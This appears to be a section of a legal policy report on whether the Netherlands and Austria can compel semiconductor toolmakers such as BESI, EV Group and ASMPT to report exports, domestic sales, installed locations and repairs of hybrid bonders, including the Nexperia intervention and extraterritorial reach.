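A Dutch minister could put BESI's hybrid bonders under export control within days, without a vote in parliament. For now, BESI can probably ship them without an export permit. Officials who want to know where the machines went must rely on customs law and general inspection powers. They can use these to check particular shipments leaving the EU from the Netherlands, even if the machines are not under export control, but the powers are poorly suited to keeping a register. They also give officials almost no access to records of bonders that BESI builds in the Netherlands and sells there or in Germany.

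The Netherlands also has an emergency law from 1952, which a minister used in 2025 to block decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia. That law is a poor basis for a register of bonders, although the Nexperia case produced a small reporting duty.

### How a minister can list a machine

The Netherlands has had its own export-control list of chip-making equipment since September 1, 2023. Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation allows such national lists. The Dutch General Customs Act lets the government regulate exports of strategic goods by decree. Article 4 of the resulting Strategic Goods Decree lets the trade minister require permits for unlisted dual-use goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The minister used this power to issue the Regulation on Advanced Semiconductor Production Equipment, whose annex describes the machines.

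The Decree covers only goods. For software and technology, the minister relies on Article 2(5) of the Strategic Services Act, a paragraph from a bill published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament.

Unlike Japanese and Korean trade law, Article 4 has no clause for carrying out treaties. The Decree has one for military goods. In the 2015–2021 version, reproduced in Wettenbank's *Besluit strategische goederen* (2024), the minister could require permits for some otherwise exempt movements of those goods if an international agreement required it. To apply Article 4 to bonders under an AI treaty, the minister would have to present the treaty as a matter of public security.

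### Three changes to the annex

The first change, in September 2024, concerned lithography. The *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), published in the Staatscourant, the official gazette, extended the permit requirement to machines that align circuit patterns somewhat less precisely than those already listed. The ministry expected nine permit applications at first and about five a year after that.

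In April 2025, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added cleaning machines, more deposition tools, and equipment that finds defects or measures alignment. It also added equipment that raises the output of a listed lithography machine by at least 1%. This second addition is a useful precedent for controlling what a toolmaker supplies after the original sale, because BESI's customers also upgrade their bonders.

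The annex became shorter in November 2025 because the EU had added many of the Dutch entries to its common list. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) keeps entries for cleaning, deposition, lithography and inspection, with the related software and technology, but has none for bonders.

One entry that could still matter to BESI covers cleaning equipment with several chambers or stations that removes oxides or contamination from surfaces without liquid. A plasma module in a hybrid bonding line might fit that description. If so, it could bring the whole line under control in the same way as a listed cleaning module under the EU list.

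The annex may have changed again since. The EU's November 2026 additions overlap with a Dutch entry for molybdenum and ruthenium deposition. In 2025, the Dutch government responded to this kind of overlap by deleting its own entries. Further deletions would not add bonders to the list, but an exporter should check the current text.

### How fast could bonders join the list?

| Change | Signed | Published | In force |
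|---|---|---|---|
| More lithography machines | September 2, 2024 | September 6, 2024 | September 7, 2024 |
| Cleaning, inspection and more deposition tools | January 13, 2025 | January 15, 2025 | April 1, 2025 |
| Removal of entries now on the EU list | November 20, 2025 | November 24, 2025 | November 15, 2025 (backdated) |

The 2024 change took effect five days after the minister signed it, but the preparation took longer because the ministry first consulted the companies concerned. For hybrid bonders, officials would need a technical description and an explanation of the security risk. The EU regulation also requires the Netherlands to notify the Commission and the other member states. The whole process would probably take a few months, or a few weeks if rushed.

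The minister could reuse much of the existing explanation. The January 2025 text justifies the controls on the grounds that advanced chips can contribute to military applications, and it includes international peace and stability among public security interests. Hybrid bonders help make the same kinds of chips. The reference to peace would also help if the minister wanted to list bonders because of an AI treaty, though BESI could still object if the minister's explanation identified no danger from the exports themselves.

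### What BESI would have to report under a permit

Once bonders were on the list, BESI would need a permit for every destination outside the EU. The ministry decides such applications case by case (Government of the Netherlands, 2025), so it could ask for the buyer, final user and site before each shipment.

The minister could then require installation reports as a permit condition. Article 4b of the Decree, in the 2015–2021 version, lets the minister attach conditions to export permits, and Article 4c allows a permit to be withdrawn if the exporter ignores them. A draft amendment in the Staatscourant (2024) would also prohibit breaking a condition, so officials could punish a missing report without stopping the exports.

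Listing would also produce some information about repairs. The annex covers specially designed components as well as whole machines, so a replacement bonding head could need its own permit. Listing would produce less information about repair advice, because the annex adopts the EU list's general notes, which exempt repair know-how in much the same way as Japanese, Korean and Singaporean law.

Listing the technology might matter more than listing the machine, because BESI builds many of its machines in Asia. If BESI's Dutch engineers needed a permit to send production drawings to a factory in Malaysia, the minister could attach conditions to that permit under Article 14 of the Strategic Services Act. Requiring BESI to report how many bonders the factory built with the drawings would be defensible, but a condition covering each machine's later repairs would be much harder to connect to the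 export of a drawing.

### Can officials ask about machines that need no permit?

Dutch customs officers can ask about an unlisted bonder because every commercial export from the EU needs a customs declaration. Article 15 of the Union Customs Code, which applies directly in the Netherlands, requires anyone involved in customs formalities or controls to provide the information officers need to carry them out. Under Article 48, officers may check a declaration after the goods have left and examine the exporter's records, including records of later dealings in the same goods.

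Suppose BESI declares an unlisted bonder for export to a plant in Taiwan. Customs could ask for the order, the invoice and the installation report to check that the machine matched the declaration and went to the declared destination. Officers could also ask for its specifications to check whether it needed a permit. Because these checks concern particular exports, they would not justify a demand for monthly updates on every bonder BESI has ever exported. The Code also requires companies to keep the relevant records for only three years.

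A second set of powers applies to technology and services. Article 17 of Wettenbank's *Wet strategische diensten* (2024), the Strategic Services Act as it stood in November 2023, provides for supervisors. The General Administrative Law Act lets Dutch supervisors demand information (Article 5:16), inspect and copy business records (5:17) and examine goods (5:18). The Strategic Services Act extends their right of entry to any place, with extra safeguards for homes.

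Everyone must cooperate with a supervisor using these powers, including a company that says it needs no permit. But Article 5:13 limits supervisors to what they reasonably need for their task. A supervisor could ask BESI about its repairs at a plant suspected of making missile electronics, because the Act restricts technical assistance for such purposes. A supervisor would have little reason to ask about routine repairs at a commercial memory plant.

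Supervisors also depend on the records BESI keeps. Article 15 of the Strategic Services Act requires records only of activities that are banned or need a permit. Dutch company law requires BESI to keep business records for seven years. Those should include repair invoices, but a free warranty repair may leave no invoice, and an invoice need not give a serial number.

If BESI refused a lawful demand, the minister could order it to comply and set a penalty for each day or week of delay, up to a stated maximum. The penalty can reflect the company's size, unlike the small fixed fines in Japan and Korea.

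### A notification duty for brokers

Article 7 of the Strategic Services Act comes closer to a standing reporting duty. Anyone who plans to provide brokering services for dual-use goods must tell the minister before doing so for the first time. The minister can also designate countries by regulation, and brokers must then report planned deals that involve exporting dual-use goods to those countries. The Act uses the EU regulation's definition of dual-use goods, which includes unlisted goods.

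Brokering can include selling goods located in one non-EU country to a buyer in another. If BESI's Dutch company sold a bonder from Malaysia to a plant in Taiwan, the sale could therefore count as brokering. With Taiwan on the minister's list, BESI might have to give notice of the sale even though the machine never entered the Netherlands and needed no permit.

As in Singapore, BESI could object that it is not a broker. Some of the Act's definitions refer to selling on behalf of others, but the EU definition that Article 7 also uses covers selling without that limit. The minister would have a better case for designating a few countries because of weapons risks than for designating every country with a memory plant. The duty would not apply if a foreign subsidiary made the whole sale without help from the Dutch office.

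### What the minister ordered at Nexperia

Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), the original text of the Goods Availability Act, allows a minister to order whoever holds goods not to change, move or use them up without permission. The minister may also order changes or proper maintenance. "Goods" include intangible property, and an order can require action outside the Netherlands. The 1952 text was meant for war and related emergencies. The current wording, quoted in a parliamentary question published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, allows a minister to issue orders in preparation for an emergency, before one begins.

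Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, producing most of its wafers in Europe and packaging most of its chips in Asia. From December 2023 it held voluntary talks with the economics ministry about security concerns.

The minister, Vincent Karremans, intervened at Nexperia on September 30, 2025, with an order that let him block decisions that could harm the company's production, knowledge or continuity. The order was to last at most a year, and normal production could continue. According to Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament dated October 14, Nexperia's chief executive was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned. Karremans feared that Europe would lose the knowledge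 and factories needed to make Nexperia's chips.

On the same day, Karremans appointed supervisors from the ministry's economic-security directorate, which also screens investments (Staatscourant, *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen*, 2025).

The next day, several Nexperia directors brought a separate case before the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes over how companies are run. The court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, appointed a director with a deciding vote, and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. In a December debate, a member of the Tweede Kamer asked whether the Act would have been enough without these measures. The Act probably would not have removed Zhang, since it regulates what happens to goods, not who runs a company.

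China responded on October 4 by requiring export permits for chips from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Delays caused shortages, and some customers had to stop production. Karremans suspended the order on November 19, after talks with China and once deliveries had begun to resume. But according to a second letter, Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), Nexperia still had to inform the minister when it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

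The order reached its one-year limit at the end of September 2026, but the fight over control of Nexperia continued. On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily management and told it to withdraw certain claims in China, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026). Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that disobeying carries a penalty of up to €300 million and that Wingtech plans to appeal. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that Nexperia is also seeking an estimated $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's Chinese business. The court-appointed officials are looking for investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

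These rulings concern the company's management and intellectual property. They do not settle whether Karremans used the Goods Availability Act lawfully, so they offer little guidance on how broadly a minister could use it.

### Could the Act support an order to BESI?

The best argument for using the Act is the duty that stayed in force after the suspension. It required a company to keep reporting the movement of equipment, which is close to what a treaty body would want from BESI. The letter cites no article as the basis for this duty. Karremans could have reasoned that a power to forbid a move includes a lesser power to require notice of it.

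A minister could try something similar with bonders by forbidding anyone to move one within the Netherlands without permission. Each application would show where a machine was and where it was going. The 1952 text also binds later holders of the goods and requires each holder to tell the next one about the order, so the restriction could still apply after BESI sells a bonder.

The main difficulty is that the Act is meant to keep goods available, while the purpose of a treaty register would be to detect secret production. If BESI's owners planned to move its bonder factories out of Europe, the minister might have grounds to block the move and demand reports about BESI's own production equipment. Those grounds would not justify asking where BESI's customers keep their machines.

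An order could also be expensive, because the 1952 text requires the state to compensate holders for any damage they suffer. The government has shown little willingness to issue another order. Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the Act as a measure for cases where nothing else can protect critical interests. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025), Karremans called another use of the Act highly unlikely.

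The investment-screening law gives the Dutch government even less power to order such reports, for the same reason as Singapore's law. It requires companies with sensitive technology to report when control changes or a third party gains significant influence, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), but not where their machines are.

### Verdict on the four records

| Record | Can the Netherlands compel it today? | Where the power runs out |
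|---|---|---|
| Export shipment | Yes, on request, for listed and unlisted machines that leave the EU from the Netherlands | No standing duty clearly covers unlisted machines, and many of BESI's machines ship from Asia |
| Home sale | Generally no; customs can ask about a machine imported from outside the EU | No law examined here gives officials a routine power over a machine built and sold in the Netherlands |
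| Installed-tool list | In part: recent exports that customs has a reason to check | Older machines, machines in the EU and most machines built abroad are missing |
| Service visit | Generally no; supervisors can ask about particular repairs if they suspect a weapons use | Routine repairs need no permit, and the Strategic Services Act requires no log of them |

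## What can Austria order EV Group to report?

Under Austria's Foreign Trade Act, the economics minister must make companies report their exports, including exports that need no permit, if Austria's international obligations require it. An AI treaty could therefore lead to a standing duty on EV Group to report its shipments, even if bonders were not on a control list. Until then, the minister can demand reports from EV Group mainly to check that it is obeying existing export rules. The act gives the minister little power over bonders that EV Group sells in Austria or Germany, and its reporting clauses don't cover repair visits.

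### A law about to change its name

The Foreign Trade Act 2011 (Außenwirtschaftsgesetz) may soon have new section numbers. A consultation draft from the economics ministry (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft, Energie und Tourismus), *Entwurf eines Bundesgesetzes, mit dem das Außenwirtschaftsgesetz 2011 geändert wird* (2026), would rename it the Sicherheitsexport-Gesetz, or Security Export Act. The draft's cover letter is dated February 16, 2026. On November 26, the economic committee of the National Council, parliament's lower house, approved the government's bill with the votes of the three governing parties and the opposition Freedom Party, according to APA-OTS's *Wirtschaftsausschuss* (2026). The Greens objected that the bill endangered Austria's neutrality.

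The National Council has the bill on its agenda for December 10, according to APA-OTS's *Parlament* (2026), so the 2011 act and its numbering still apply. The bill will probably pass, since the parties that backed it in committee hold a large majority, but the upper house must also consider it. The ministry originally expected the changes to take effect in 2026, which leaves very little time. The bill may differ in detail from the February draft.

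| Subject | Act in force | February draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty based on international obligations | Section 19(2) | Section 18(1) |
| Reporting duty authorised by EU law | Section 19(3) | Section 18(2), extended to technical assistance |
| Demands for reports, and inspections | Section 63 | Section 63 |
| Austrian list of unlisted dual-use goods | No separate section | Section 14a |

### The treaty clause

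Section 19(2), reproduced in the legal database JUSLINE's *§ 19 AußWG 2011 Meldepflichten*, requires the minister to create a reporting duty by regulation when international obligations "within the meaning of section 4" call for it, or when companies might otherwise evade an Austrian permit requirement. The duty can cover imports, exports, transit and brokering, and the minister can apply it to trade with all countries outside the EU or only some.

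Austria's treaty clause lets the minister require reports without otherwise restricting exports, unlike the main treaty clauses in Japanese and Korean trade law. The minister must require reports if the treaty makes them necessary, but a treaty that merely encouraged reporting would not be enough.

Section 4 of the act, headed "Compliance with international obligations", is one of the criteria for granting permits and determines whether an AI treaty would count without an amendment. If the section refers to Austria's obligations in general, a new treaty would count as soon as it bound Austria, but if it is a closed list, parliament would have to add the treaty first.

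Other parts of the act support both readings. Section 19(1) deals separately with reports required by UN Security Council resolutions, EU foreign-policy acts and decisions of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, so section 19(2) must be meant for other obligations, most obviously those in treaties. But section 63 refers to the obligations "named" in section 4, which suggests a list. An official drafting the regulation would have to settle this from the wording of section 4, which the February draft does not change.

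The doubt need not delay a treaty for long, because the National Council could amend section 4 when it votes on the treaty. The Austrian constitution requires the Council to approve treaties that change or supplement statutes, so it would probably be voting on an AI treaty anyway.

If the EU joined the treaty without its member states, Austria would have to comply under EU law, and EV Group could argue that this duty was not an international obligation of the kind section 19(2) requires. The EU would then probably have to adopt its own reporting rules.

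### What would EV Group have to report?

The minister's regulation must specify exactly what the duty covers, including the goods, the kinds of trade, the destination countries, the end user and the intended use. These items are examples, so the minister could probably also ask for a serial number and an installation address. The regulation can require documents proving the end use if the ministry needs them to apply the act's permit criteria.

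EV Group would have to report each machine before shipping it. The ministry must confirm receipt within three working days, and EV Group cannot ship the machine until the ministry does so. If the ministry suspects that the shipment conflicts with the permit criteria, it can hold the machine for up to two weeks after the report while it decides whether to require a permit.

A treaty body would thus learn of a planned delivery in advance, but the plan could change. EV Group might truthfully report that a bonder was going to one plant in Taiwan, and the customer might then install it in another. The treaty body would need a second report to confirm the installation, and section 19 is a doubtful basis for requiring one because it concerns the export itself.

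The February draft, Parlament Österreich's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Außenwirtschaftsgesetz 2011 geändert wird*, would ease the procedure for exporters and give officials more time to act. Under draft section 18a, the ministry would have five working days to confirm a report and a month to announce that it may require a permit. The exporter could ship while waiting for the confirmation and would have to stop only if the ministry made such an announcement.

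The treaty clause could also cover machines that never enter Austria. Parlament Österreich's *Textgegenüberstellung*, a side-by-side comparison of the current and proposed texts, shows that brokering already includes selling goods located in one non-EU country for delivery to another, as well as an owner's decision to move its own goods between two such countries. EV Group could therefore hardly argue that a company selling its own machines is not a broker, as ASMPT or BESI might. If its Austrian head office sent a demonstration bonder from the United States to Korea, the minister could require a report.

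### What can the minister demand before a treaty?

Section 19(3) may already allow Austria to require regular reports. Under it, the minister must require reports on dual-use goods that need no permit if officials need the reports to examine the goods' end use more closely. The act defines dual-use goods much as the EU's Dual-Use Regulation does, so unlisted bonders almost certainly qualify.

This clause applies only where EU law provides a matching authorisation. The best candidate is Article 28 of the Regulation, on gathering information about dual-use orders and transactions. EV Group could object that gathering information about an order is different from making every exporter report in advance. The ministry could answer that Article 28 covers "any" order and leaves the method to national law. Even if the ministry won, it would have to use the reports to examine end uses, a narrower purpose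 than keeping a register for a treaty body.

The minister has a firmer power to ask single questions. Under section 63, in JUSLINE's *§ 63 AußWG 2011 Allgemeine Kontrollmaßnahmen*, the minister can demand reports and evidence "at any time", with a reasonable deadline, but only to monitor compliance with the act, the EU's dual-use and sanctions rules, or the obligations in section 4. The minister doesn't need to suspect an offence.

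If EV Group shipped an unlisted bonder to Taiwan last year without applying for a permit, the ministry could ask for the machine's specifications, the order and the end user's name to check whether the export needed one. EV Group could not refuse just because the export was unrestricted, since the ministry can only establish that by asking. Singapore's section 11 probably gives officials less authority to request such information.

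The ministry would have more trouble justifying a demand for the current location of every bonder EV Group has ever exported. It also could not easily use section 63 to require monthly reports, because section 19 sets out when the minister may create a general reporting duty and what the regulation must specify.

Austrian customs officers can also check EV Group's past exports under the Union Customs Code, as Dutch officers can check BESI's.

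### Inspections

Section 63 also lets officials enter premises, question staff, copy records and take photographs. They can require a company to carry out particular operations if the effort and cost are proportionate to the purpose of the check. An inspector might, for example, require EV Group to open a machine's control software and show the serial number stored there. The ministry can have outside experts inspect a company's books and stock only if it first concludes that it cannot check effectively in another way.

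Officials must normally give the owner at least a week's notice. They can arrive unannounced if they have reason to suspect a breach, but they must inform the owner or a representative on entering and explain the suspicion. If delay would be dangerous and nobody is available, they can explain afterwards. A week's notice does little harm when officials want to compare EV Group's shipping files with its reports, but it would weaken a search for an undeclared machine.

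### Does a repair visit count as technical assistance?

Under the February draft, an EV Group engineer who flies from Austria to Taiwan to repair a bonder would be providing technical assistance. The definition covers any technical support connected with repair, assembly, testing or maintenance. It applies when an Austrian citizen, or a person or company based in Austria, provides the support outside the EU. Because the definition also includes "any other technical service", it is hard to read as excluding an engineer who only replaces a part. EV Group might still argue for that exclusion, since the definition's examples, such as instruction and training, all involve passing on knowledge.

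The act in force regulates technical assistance in sections 22 to 24 as a type of transaction separate from exports. A repair visit fits most naturally in that category. But this classification doesn't help the minister obtain reports, because sections 19(2) and 19(3) mention only the movement and brokering of goods.

The minister could still issue a treaty-based regulation under section 19(2) requiring EV Group to report the parts of a repair that count as exports. Spare parts are ordinary exported goods. The act also counts technology as "goods", including unpublished knowledge of how to install or maintain equipment. Emailing a repair manual from Austria to Taiwan is therefore an export, as is describing the procedure over the telephone. Giving the customer an electronic copy of the manual during a visit can count too. The regulation would not cover a visit in which an engineer brought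 no new documents and adjusted the machine by hand.

Draft section 18(2) would partly fill this gap by letting the minister require reports on technical assistance for dual-use goods, even if the work needs no permit. But EU law would have to authorise the reporting duty, and the reports would have to be necessary for examining end use. Article 8 of the Dual-Use Regulation, which governs technical assistance, focuses on weapons and military uses, so the minister would probably have to rely on Article 28. The end-use condition is easier to meet, since an engineer who has just worked on a bonder knows whether it is running and often what it is making.

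The draft does not add technical assistance to the treaty clause, draft section 18(1), so if an AI treaty required reports on repairs, the minister would have to use the EU route or ask parliament for a new power. Adding "technical assistance" to that clause would solve most of this problem.

The draft would also limit the act's own technical-assistance rules, in sections 22 to 24, to defence goods, according to the explanatory notes (Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*), because the EU regulation now covers dual-use goods directly. Neither version would cover an engineer's visit to a plant in Dresden or Villach, at least under the draft's definition, because both cities are in the EU and the usual customer there is also from the EU.

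### Could Austria put bonders on its own list?

The February draft would let Austria create a national list of dual-use goods, as the Netherlands has done. *Vorblatt und wirkungsorientierte Folgenabschätzung* (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft, Energie und Tourismus, 2026) gives the blockage in the international export-control regimes as the reason for the new power.

Austria could not use this power on its own initiative. Under draft section 14a, another member state must already require a permit for the goods, or one of the regimes must be discussing a proposal to control them. The minister must also need the control for security or to prevent repression, terrorism or the spread of weapons. If the Netherlands required a permit for hybrid bonders, Austria could follow, provided the Dutch description also covered EV Group's wafer-to-wafer machines. A description written around BESI's machines,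 which place individual chips, might not cover them.

Once bonders needed permits, the ministry could attach reporting duties to those permits. A company that ships regularly to the same customers can get a global permit, which covers many deliveries. Draft section 16(2) would require the holder to report its deliveries every year, and the minister would specify by regulation what the reports must contain. This would create a standing duty to report exported bonders, although an annual report might arrive many months after a machine was delivered.

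The ministry based its estimates on about 700 dual-use applications and reports a year. A rule covering every grinder, saw and bonder that crosses the Austrian border could add noticeably to that number, and so to the ministry's workload. A regulation limited to a few models would be easier to administer and to defend in court.

### Sales in Austria and Germany

The transactions defined in the act do not include sales within Austria, such as EV Group selling a bonder from its factory in St. Florian am Inn to a chip plant in Villach. A sale to Dresden counts as a "transfer within the European Union", but section 19 covers only trade with countries outside the EU's customs territory. The minister could use the treaty clause, which covers imports, to register machines that Austrian plants import from Japan or Singapore, but the register would not include bonders that those plants bought from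 EV Group in Austria.

If Austria joined an AI treaty, section 63 might allow the ministry to obtain EV Group's domestic sales records. One of the section's purposes is to monitor compliance with the international obligations in section 4, and that part of the text doesn't mention borders. If the treaty obliged Austria to declare every bonder on its territory, the ministry could argue that it needed the records to monitor compliance.

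EV Group could answer, with good reason, that the obligation to declare would bind the Austrian state and that no Austrian law would yet have imposed it on companies. Section 63 also requires officials announcing an inspection to say that they are checking compliance with foreign-trade rules, which suggests that the whole power concerns foreign trade. The constitution's requirement of a statutory basis supports that narrower reading. The government has also treated a treaty's reporting duties as a matter for legislation before. In Parlament Österreich's *Vorblatt*, it said that Austria had to implement most of the wider duties in a nuclear safeguards protocol through national law.

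Draft section 61a would extend the act to domestic sales for the first time, in a small way. A company that sells goods on the EU control list to a buyer in Austria would have to note on its invoices and other sales papers that the goods are subject to control if they leave the EU. The company would not have to send these papers to the ministry, but section 63 lets the ministry monitor compliance with the act, so officials could ask to see the invoices to check for the note. If bonders were on the EU list, these checks could show officials who bought them. Using the checks to compile a full register would face the same objection as using section 63 letters to create a monthly return.

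### Investment control

Officials would learn little about machines from investment control. Austria used to review foreign takeovers under section 25a of the Foreign Trade Act, but in 2020 parliament repealed that section and gave investment control its own statute. The rules respond to direct investment from outside the EU and to the EU's screening regulation, according to the Bundeskanzleramt's *Erläuterungen*.

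As in Singapore and the Netherlands, officials reviewing a takeover would have little reason to ask for serial numbers or repair dates. They could use such a review to question EV Group only if someone bid for the company.

### What does refusal cost?

The act divides breaches into crimes, which the courts try, and administrative offences, which authorities punish themselves. A company that ignores a reporting duty in its export permit can currently face criminal proceedings. The bill would separate reporting duties from other permit conditions and make it only an administrative offence to breach them. Its supporters call this decriminalisation, and it would matter to EV Group because Austrian courts can fine companies for crimes on a scale tied to their earnings. But officials may be more willing to punish a late installation report if they don't need a prosecutor.

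Under section 63, a company that has broken a ban, a permit requirement or a reporting duty must also pay the costs of the procedure, including the cost of monitoring.

Delay could be a stronger threat than either. Under section 19, EV Group cannot lawfully export a machine it has not reported. The February draft would extend this pressure to unlisted goods that raise a specific concern. If the minister has indications that an export might endanger public security, draft section 20 would require the minister to tell the exporter what they are and to order specified further information. The export would then have to wait for the ministry's decision. The ministry's three months to decide would start only once it had everything it asked for, so an exporter that refused to answer would delay its own shipment. The minister would need concrete grounds each time, which makes this a poor way to collect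 routine data.

### Verdict on the four records

| Record | Can Austria compel it today? | Where the power runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Export shipment | Yes, on request, for listed and unlisted machines that leave the EU from Austria; a standing duty under section 19(3) is arguable | Officials need an export-control or customs reason until a treaty counts under section 4 |
| Home sale | Generally no; customs can ask about a machine imported from outside the EU | The act does not regulate ordinary sales inside Austria, and a sale to Germany is not an export |
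| Installed-tool list | In part: a one-off list of exports that officials have a reason to check | Nobody has to update the list, and machines in Austria and the rest of the EU are missing |
| Service visit | Generally no, though officials can ask about spare parts and repair know-how sent outside the EU | The reporting clauses in force do not mention technical assistance, and the draft would add it only where EU law allows |

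## Can an order reach tools, records and engineers abroad?

A government can usually order a company based in its country to hand over records the company keeps abroad, and often records it can get from a foreign subsidiary. If the company refuses, the government can punish it at home. But the government cannot send inspectors into the subsidiary's factory or collect a fine there unless the other country agrees. BESI and ASMPT build and repair many of their machines through foreign subsidiaries, so their home governments would depend heavily on the records the head offices hold or can get.

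International law sets only the outer limits of such an order. A Dutch minister who wanted files that BESI keeps in Malaysia would also need a Dutch statute that covers them, and this requirement is usually harder to meet than those limits.

### Territory, nationality and control

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, said in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but has wide freedom to make rules about people and events abroad. States now generally accept that such rules need a genuine link to the state that makes them. The two safest links are territory, which lets a state regulate what happens on its soil, and nationality, which lets it regulate what its own citizens and companies do anywhere.

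A company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office. The International Court of Justice applied that rule in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), when it refused to let Belgium bring a claim on behalf of the Belgian shareholders of a Canadian company. BESI's subsidiary in Malaysia is therefore a Malaysian company, even though a Dutch parent owns it, and the Netherlands has to go through the parent to reach it.

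An order to a parent company can reach a subsidiary's records as far as the parent controls the subsidiary. A parent that owns all the shares can normally tell the subsidiary to send a file to head office. The subsidiary's directors might refuse if sending it would break local law, and the parent could then argue that it had done what it could. Dutch law requires only the cooperation that a supervisor can reasonably demand.

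In *KBR v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the UK Supreme Court ruled that a statute allowing investigators to demand documents did not extend to a foreign company with no business in Britain, although it would have covered a British company's documents abroad. The investigators had handed a notice to an officer of an American engineering company who was in London for a meeting, demanding documents that the company held in the United States. Singapore's courts often draw on English decisions, so a notice to ASMPT's Malaysian company would probably also fail if it were handed to a manager passing through Changi Airport. ASMPT's Cayman parent is easier to reach because its head office is in Singapore.

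### The Nuctech case

The EU courts have been dealing with a similar dispute since 2024. That April the European Commission inspected the Polish and Dutch premises of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, over suspected foreign subsidies. Officials asked for the mailboxes of several employees there. Nuctech refused access, saying the emails were on its parent's servers in China, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Order Highlights the European Commission's Extensive Dawn Raid Powers* (2024).

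Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* recounts that the President of the EU's General Court declined to suspend the Commission's demands on August 12, 2024. Nuctech lost its appeal in March 2025. Junck, Simon and colleagues read the August order as holding that EU subsidiaries can lawfully be required to give access to data held by a parent overseas. By their account, EU law covers conduct abroad that has significant effects in the EU, so the Commission may request information even from non-EU companies.

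A refusal to suspend a demand is not a final ruling that the demand was lawful, so that reading gives an interim order too much weight. The General Court heard the full challenge only on April 14, 2026. Crofts (2026), in *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands for Chinese data*, reports that Nuctech defended a company's freedom to structure its own IT systems. The Commission's lawyers answered that businesses active in the EU must not hinder enforcement.

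A Dutch order to BESI would in one respect be easier to justify than the order to Nuctech's subsidiaries, because BESI can instruct its subsidiaries, whereas Nuctech's had little power to make their parent open a server. But the argument from effects would help the Netherlands less, because a bonder delivered to a well-known plant in Taiwan has hardly any effect in the Netherlands, while foreign subsidies can distort the EU market.

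### Where BESI and ASMPT build and service bonders

| | BESI | ASMPT |
|---|---|---|
| Parent company | BE Semiconductor Industries N.V., Netherlands | ASMPT Limited, Cayman Islands |
| Head office | Duiven, Netherlands | Singapore |
| Development | Die-bonding group led from Switzerland, with development in Austria | Singapore is the main research centre for advanced packaging |
| Production | Cleanrooms for hybrid and thermocompression bonders in Malaysia and Singapore | Semiconductor equipment in Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong, mainland China and elsewhere |
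| Taiwan | A sales and service office, but no Taiwanese subsidiary in the group accounts | A Hong Kong subsidiary sells semiconductor equipment there |

The only systems Besi makes in Europe are highly customised ones, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its Asian sites make everything else, and it doubled its cleanroom capacity in Malaysia in 2025. In April 2026, Besi announced that it is also adding production of ordinary assembly machines in Vietnam to free space in Malaysia for more advanced tools (Besi, 2026).

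Besi's Dutch operating company has little to do with bonders. Besi's *Company Overview* places the die-bonding group's headquarters in Steinhausen, Switzerland. An Austrian subsidiary in Radfeld develops machines for the Swiss company, while the Dutch company, in Duiven, designs equipment that moulds, trims and cuts packages. Dutch permits for production drawings are therefore a weaker way to learn what the Malaysian factory builds, because the drawings for a bonder may go there straight from Austria or Switzerland. Austria, which has to deal with EV Group anyway, may have a better claim than the Netherlands to question Besi's developers.

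ASMPT's operations are more scattered. ASMPT's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports about 9,000 employees, including 4,000 in mainland China, 900 in Singapore and 700 in Malaysia. Its list of principal subsidiaries describes several as makers of "semiconductor equipment", which doesn't distinguish bonders from other machines. The descriptions also don't show which company employs the service engineers.

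The Cayman parent directly owns both the Singapore and the Malaysian manufacturer, so they are sister companies. If Singapore ordered the local manufacturer to produce the Malaysian company's files, the manufacturer could answer that it has no power over its sister company. Singapore would do better to address the order to the Cayman parent at its head office.

### A bonder from Malaysia to Taiwan

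Suppose Besi APac, BESI's subsidiary in Shah Alam, Malaysia, assembles a hybrid bonder and ships it to a packaging plant in Taiwan, where a Taiwanese affiliate installs and services it. The affiliate is an assumption. BESI's engineers in Taiwan may instead work for a branch of another group company.

| Record | Who could demand it, and from whom | Where the order fails |
|---|---|---|
| Export shipment | Malaysia, from Besi APac; Taiwan, from the importer | Dutch customs has no declaration to check |
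| Home sale (if the buyer were in Malaysia instead) | Malaysia, from Besi APac or the buyer | Nothing crosses a border, and the sale has no link to the Netherlands except ownership |
| Installed-tool list | Taiwan, from the plant or the affiliate; the Netherlands, from the parent, if a statute allowed it | The parent may not know if the plant has moved or sold the machine |
| Service visit | Taiwan, from the affiliate; Singapore, for spare parts sent from there | A repair without new parts may leave no record outside Taiwan |

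Besi's parent could almost certainly get the shipping file from Shah Alam, but no Dutch law clearly entitles the Dutch government to ask for it. The notification duty for brokers might apply if staff in Duiven negotiated the sale, but Besi describes its Singapore company as the die-bonding group's primary contact point in Asia, so the sale may have been negotiated there. Singapore's own brokering rule does not yet cover bonders. Japan is better prepared for this kind of trade because it could require permission when Disco itself sells a machine from one foreign country to another.

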